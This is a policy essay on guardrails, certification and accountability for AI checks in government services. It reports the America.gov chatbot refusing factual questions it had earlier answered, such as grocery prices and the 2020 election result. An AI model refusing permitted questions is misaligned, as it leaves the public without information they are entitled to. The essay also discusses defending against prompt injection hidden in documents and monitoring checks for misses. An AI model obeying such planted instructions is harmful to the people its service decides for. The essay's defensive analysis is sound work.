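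Nobody had corrected the translated policies before that test. In a separate study of an airline's refund policy, several hours of human correction raised the share of valid answers approved from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The test had only 18 faulty examples, so the true error rate could still be about 15%. Some of the examples had also guided the corrections.

The check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* adds that it works only in English, returns findings without blocking anything, and doesn't protect against prompt injection. AWS recommends using it with a content filter.

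### The right rule and the wrong number

A solver or a rules engine takes its facts as given. When a model supplies them, a mistake can happen before the rule runs, in what might be called the translation gap. Here is the 5-hectare rule applied to four scanned leases:

| The lease says | The model reads | The rule's verdict | The correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 hectares | 4.8 | Eligible | Eligible |
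| 4,8 hectares | 48 | Not eligible | Eligible |
| 12 acres | 12 | Not eligible | Eligible (about 4.9 hectares) |
| 6.2 hectares | 4.2 | Eligible | Not eligible |

The code makes no mistake in any row, and every figure passes the format check. An auditor who looked only at the log would see a sound rule and a verdict that followed from it.

Suppose the model misreads the land area in 2% of 10,000 leases. Most of those 200 errors may not matter, because a farmer whose 2.4 hectares are read as 2.1 is still eligible. But if a quarter of the errors put the area on the wrong side of the 5-hectare limit, 50 farmers get the wrong decision even though the rule was applied correctly.

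The farmer's own words are harder to translate than a number. If someone writes "I work my mother's land", a model has to decide whether that gives them a right to farm it, and the people who wrote the scheme may never have considered the case. The check can also miss facts that the policy has no variable for. In an example from AWS, a student claims they can hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The check might approve the claim if the policy has no variable for whether the note is fake. A forged lease could pass the subsidy rule for the same reason.

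Turning the legal text into rules leaves a gap too. The airline's policy said passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a five-hour delay, but did not make clear whether this covered people who still took the flight. Automatic translation also tended to miss exceptions stated elsewhere in the document. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which presents a system for translating written requirements into logic, reports scores of 96.4% and 100% on two carefully filtered test sets. On real driving law, the main obstacle was matching the words of the law to the facts that the logic can refer to.

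An agency can narrow the gap by relying on the model for fewer facts. If the land registry holds the farm's size, the service should take it from there. If only a lease exists, the service can show the farmer the figure the model read from it before applying the rule. An honest farmer will object if the model misreads the lease and puts the farm over the limit at 48 hectares, but a farmer with 6.2 hectares has no reason to correct a reading of 4.2 that makes the farm eligible. An official therefore needs to check some of the leases that the model reads as eligible, starting with those just under the limit.

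### What fixed rules can't judge

No written rule can reliably detect a cruel letter, an irrelevant answer or a message from someone in danger, so an agency needs a trained model or a person to check for these.

Fixed rules can still limit the damage when a learned check fails. Suppose a fraudster finds wording that fools the check every time. If the code allows each farmer only one payment of 200 per season, sent to that farmer's registered account, 50 successful attacks in one season would cost at most 10,000 and require 50 identities. Without the limit, one successful attack could cost far more.

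The same approach works for letters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a design in which the model can only choose from a list of predefined actions. If the agency gave its model a set of approved letters, the model could still send the wrong one, but it couldn't insult the farmer or invent a promise.

Spending limits don't help a farmer whose claim the service wrongly refuses. Preventing wrongful refusals takes a different rule, such as one that lets the software approve a claim on its own but requires an official's decision before any refusal.

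For a service like the subsidy, the risks and checks match up roughly as follows:

| Risk | Fixed-rule check | Learned check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data in a message | Patterns for card numbers and email addresses | Classifier for names and health details | Unusual wording hides the data |
| Forged certificate | Digital signature | Model that looks for signs of forgery in scanned papers | The genuine certificate is out of date |
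| Misapplied eligibility rule | Rules as code | Usually unnecessary | A model misreads a fact, or the code misstates the law |
| Payment that is too large or goes to the wrong account | Permission limit | Usually unnecessary | Fraud stays within the limit |
| Hidden instruction in a document | Fixed plan, with a strict format for extracted values | Prompt injection classifier | The instruction changes a value |
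| Answer that leaves out a condition | Logic solver, after a model translates the answer | Model that compares the answer with the guidance | The translation is wrong, or the check rejects a good answer |
| Abuse or irrelevant text | Approved letters, for the service's own replies | Content filter or relevance classifier | The filter misreads dialect or context |
| Message from someone in danger | Emergency number on every page | Crisis classifier, followed by a person | The classifier misses the message |

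## Who sets the policy, certifies the check and answers for it

An agency could test and approve every check in that table and be running different checks six months later because a supplier had updated a model or an official had rewritten a policy. The DPI-AI Framework's paper therefore suggests certifying AI blocks continuously, Biometric Update reports. The paper leaves open who should validate an AI block and against what criteria.

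### What continuous certification would need

A certificate is only useful if it names an exact version of the model, the policy and the threshold. *Statement 25*, part of the Australian government's AI standard, requires agencies to use version control for their models and suggests recording each model's training data and settings. An agency that runs its own model can keep it unchanged, but one that rents a model depends on the supplier to offer fixed versions, which suppliers eventually retire.

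The certifier also needs test messages that the supplier hasn't seen. Suppose the test includes 400 messages that the check should stop, and a supplier tries 20 versions of the check, each with a true miss rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, the best version will typically miss only about 3% of those messages, by luck. The certifier should therefore keep the messages secret, limit attempts and regularly replace some of them with new messages.

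The check must be retested after every change of model or policy, and small differences between versions are hard to interpret. Suppose the old version missed 20 of the 400 messages. The new one catches 4 of those but misses 10 that the old one caught, so its miss rate is 6.5% instead of 5%. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least this bad for the new one would occur about 9% of the time. The certifier needs either more messages or a preset rule for how much doubt to accept.

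A check can get worse even if nobody changes it, because people start writing about new things in new ways. Officials can estimate the share of stops that are wrong by reading a sample of stopped messages. Misses are harder to find because bad messages are rare among those that pass. The agency can test for misses by planting known bad messages in the live traffic, though this covers only the kinds of abuse that somebody thought to write. If it plants 200 a month, a check with a 5% miss rate should pass about 10 of them, and 25 would be a clear warning.

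The agency should publish the error rates for each language. This would help attackers very little unless the agency also published the messages that got through.

Finally, someone needs the authority to withdraw the check, and the service needs something to use instead, such as the previous version or a queue for staff to review. If the log records which model version produced each verdict, the agency can also find everyone a faulty version stopped and reopen their cases.

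### Who does this already

In January 2026, the European standards organisation ETSI published TS 104 008, a specification for continuously assessing AI systems. ETSI (2026) presents it as a way to support the monitoring duties in the EU's AI Act. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* explains the procedure. The system's provider turns the applicable rules into measurable limits. Software then compares logs and test results with those limits whenever the model is updated, the data shifts or a scheduled date arrives. Named people are responsible for each system's risks, and outside auditors can inspect the evidence.

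The weak point is that the provider is in charge of turning rules into limits and can also choose to assess itself. A filter that misses half of all threats in Tamil could pass every round if nobody had set a limit for Tamil. For a public service, the agency or a regulator should set the limits.

Singapore already has a tool for the retesting, called Litmus. GovTech Singapore's *Litmus* describes it as a service that teams can connect to their development pipeline (the automated sequence that tests and releases new code), so that the safety tests run again when the code changes. According to UNDP's *Responsible AI* (2025), Litmus tests both the underlying model and the application built on it. Testing the application matters because a model that behaves well alone may still reveal personal data once a team connects it to case files.

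In August 2025, Litmus and Sentinel were in pilot use, and Singapore planned to share them with other governments. Litmus gives development teams evidence, but it isn't a certifier that can withdraw a product. GovTech builds Litmus, Sentinel and LionGuard, so an agency that relies on all three would benefit from a second opinion from outside GovTech.

Outside testing has its own difficulties. AI Verify Foundation (2025) describes a pilot in which two specialist firms, PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI, tested a public-facing chatbot for harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. The firms had no standard benchmarks for interpreting the results, and the platform was upgraded during the tests. Singapore's IMDA has since published its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), which draws on tests by more than 30 companies but is voluntary.

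Statement 32 of Australia's standard describes release systems that halt when a test fails and keep unverified changes out of live services. This works for changes the agency makes itself, but if a supplier changes a rented model without changing its address, the agency's release system may never detect it.

### Writing the policy, running the check and deciding the case

With a shared check, three bodies may each have a part in one refusal. For the farm subsidy, the division might look like this:

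| Responsibility | Who has it | What they should be able to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the policy | The ministry in charge of the scheme | Why the rule exists, and how many false alarms are acceptable |
| Running the check | The central digital agency | Which version gave the verdict, and how often it errs |
| Deciding the case | An official in the payments office | Why this farmer didn't get the money |

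In practice these responsibilities overlap. A developer who raises one of the adjustable thresholds in GovTech Singapore's Sentinel has changed the policy, perhaps without telling anyone responsible for it. The team running a check can also change policy by redefining a category, as GovTech did with "hateful" in LionGuard 2, and the change affects every agency that uses the check.

A check can also end up deciding the case. If the service turns every "stop" into a refusal and no official looks at it, nobody at the payments office can explain the decision. According to UNDP, Sentinel can also modify harmful replies, as well as flag or stop them. An agency that sent a modified letter would be answerable for wording that no official had chosen.

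### The America.gov refusals

The US government launched an AI chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026. Within hours it was refusing questions it had just answered. The White House's National Design Studio built the site and the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it, according to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026). The chatbot draws its answers from about 29,000 government websites, using Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok.

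At first the chatbot contradicted several of President Trump's claims, including that fraud decided the 2020 election. While Trump was still speaking at the launch, it began replying that it couldn't answer "political questions" (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*). It gave the same reply to questions about Trump's impeachments and felony convictions.

The chatbot's refusals were inconsistent. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) describes a question about grocery prices that the chatbot answered with official data on the first morning and refused that afternoon. By the evening it was answering such questions again. The next morning it wouldn't tell Lotz who had won the 2020 election, but it told a colleague in Arkansas, according to *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026). By the time the article came out that afternoon,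 Lotz was getting answers too. *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the chatbot declined to discuss the election that day but still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

The reports don't establish why this happened. The White House said only that the site would "continue to be updated", and the GSA didn't immediately respond to Lotz's request for information about its guardrails. A change in the answers doesn't by itself show that anyone ordered it, though Legum blames the administration, as does the headline on Weissert's article.

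David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz some innocent explanations. A factual question on a charged subject may be close to the limit of what a model treats as too political, so its response varies by chance. Gemini and Grok may also treat the same question differently. The site stores some answers for up to two hours, so one person could get a reply from before a change and another a reply from after it. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organisation that evaluates AI, also thought chance could be responsible, but said the guardrails could be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants.

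Nesting's explanations account well for two reporters getting different replies at the same time, but less well for refusals that began within hours of the launch, on questions the chatbot had been answering. Someone probably changed the instructions or a filter that day, but the reason could have been either political pressure or a hurried attempt to keep the chatbot to public services. A badly worded rule against "political commentary" might easily have blocked a question about grocery prices.

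A dated record of each policy version, with the name of whoever approved it, would probably let outsiders tell a change of policy from a faulty check, which they can't do without one. The difference will matter more in 2027, when the government plans to let people complete applications on the site, including for Medicare, because a mistaken refusal could delay someone's health insurance.

### What the law requires

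The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for high-risk systems. Article 3 defines a safety component as a part of a product or AI system that performs a safety function for it, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A filter that keeps dangerous advice out of a chatbot's replies arguably fits this definition, but that alone doesn't make it high-risk. Under Article 6 and the annexes, safety components are high-risk when they are part of certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, or of critical infrastructure, such as the water supply. A filter on a subsidy inbox probably isn't part of either.

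A check is more likely to be high-risk because of what an agency uses it for. Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw those benefits. A model that assesses welfare claims would be covered, and one that assesses claims for a farm subsidy might be if the subsidy counts as an essential benefit. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, so the supplier of a document check could argue that its product only prepares the official's decision. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people.

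Article 14 requires a high-risk check to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 15 requires the check to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout its life, including against inputs designed to cause mistakes. The provider must state its accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't set a maximum miss rate, so a supplier and an agency can disagree about what is "appropriate".

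The original Act applied these duties to benefit systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses listed in Annex III and August 2028 at the latest for regulated products. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states appear to have agreed on those dates in May 2026. An agency should therefore plan for December 2027 but confirm the date in the current text of the Act.

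EU data protection law may apply sooner. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a team that runs a check and returns only a score could legally count as making the decision if the payments office nearly always follows that score.

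Britain relies more on disclosure. Government policy requires central departments to publish a transparency record for algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. GOV.UK Chat's record is useful because it names the model that does the checking, but it describes the service only as it was on one date. A check shared by 20 services should have its own record, so that departments don't have to update 20 records whenever the check's model changes.

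### Whether a person can catch the check's mistakes

Governments and suppliers tend to offer human review as the final safeguard. GovTech Singapore's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) promises that people will keep oversight of all AI-assisted decisions affecting citizens. But Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to algorithms that are wrong and override ones that are right. The promise of oversight then makes a poor system look acceptable and lets the agency and its supplier shift the blame to the official who signed the decision.

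Some evidence is more favourable to human reviewers. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied an American child welfare hotline where a fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. Unlike an official who sees only a farmer's name and a score of 0.91, they had heard the calls and could look up the families' records, so they had information they could use to question a score.

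Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested Dutch citizens and civil servants and found no general tendency to follow an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. But the civil servants took part soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm that had harmed families claiming childcare benefits, and this may have made them unusually wary.

A broader 2024 review of 106 experiments, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when they were less accurate. As AI checks improve, having a person review every case could therefore make decisions worse on average.

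This supports Green's main proposal, that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that its form of oversight works and get public approval based on that evidence. There is still a case for review, since a farmer who appeals needs someone who can look at evidence the check never had. The agency could test its reviewers in the same way as it tests the check. Suppose it secretly adds 100 wrongful refusals to their queue and they overturn 30. The agency would then know that human review leaves 70% of such errors in place, and that reviewers need more time or better information. It could also ask them to judge some cases themselves before they see the check's verdict.

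### After a wrongful refusal

People can't challenge a refusal they don't know about. If a filter silently discards a farmer's message, the farmer may think the office is slow. The service should tell the farmer that it has stopped the message, that software made the assessment, and what happens next.

The farmer also needs a reason specific enough to answer, such as "the dates on your lease don't match" rather than "your message did not meet our guidelines", so that they can send the right page. A check that returns only a score doesn't give a reason, so an official has to find one or accept that there isn't one and release the case.

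The other route must avoid the check that caused the problem. An appeal form that runs through the same filter could reject the farmer's account of being wrongly stopped. Singapore's government has kept such a route for its new information chatbot, which doesn't replace helplines or the officers who talk to the public, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). The official who handles the complaint also needs the power to reverse the refusal and to report the error to whoever runs the check. Universal DPI Safeguards goes further and calls for impartial adjudication of grievances, which would take disputed cases away from the agency that made the mistake.

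Agencies shouldn't use the number of appeals as an error rate. In the earlier example of a million messages a month, the check raised 9,990 false alarms. If 2% of the people affected appealed, the agency would receive about 200 appeals and might conclude that the check was working well.

### Owning the system and buying the check

Hilton argues that governments should own the orchestration layer, because leaving a company becomes too expensive once it supplies the models, the guardrails and the software that connects them to government records. Hilton cites payments, where private systems such as Mastercard's Vocalink became established before public alternatives had matured. With a public layer, an agency could run two suppliers' products side by side and replace the worse one. Hilton's job at OpenFn may influence this view, but the concern about dependence is sound, and the *DPI-AI Framework*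 also aims to avoid lock-in to one supplier.

There is a good case for buying the checks themselves. Few agencies could pay for the thousands of hours of attacks used to test Anthropic's classifiers, and a large supplier sees new kinds of attack across many customers. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, lists automated guardrails among the measures that responsible developers already build into their services. Its members sell such services, but an agency that rents a model would be foolish to turn down good protection that comes with it.

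However, buyers may not know what they are getting. Sanchez-Graells's *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?* highlights a finding by UK regulators that some buyers struggled to recognise when a product they were buying contained an algorithm. Sellers didn't always tell them. An agency in that position can't test for errors in a check it doesn't know it has, and it would be no better at building one.

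Singapore combines the two approaches, offering agencies approved commercial models behind Sentinel's checks. Thian reports in *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs* that one of these checks, LionGuard 2, is open source. Another government could therefore adapt it. GovTech built LionGuard 2 on OpenAI's embedding model, so a publicly owned check can still depend on a commercial supplier.

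Most agencies would probably do best to buy the learned checks and keep control of the policy, the logs, the secret test messages and the software that enforces verdicts. The contract should give the agency notice before any model change, time to test the new version, and the right to publish the error rates it finds. It should also let the agency keep using the old version until the new one passes.
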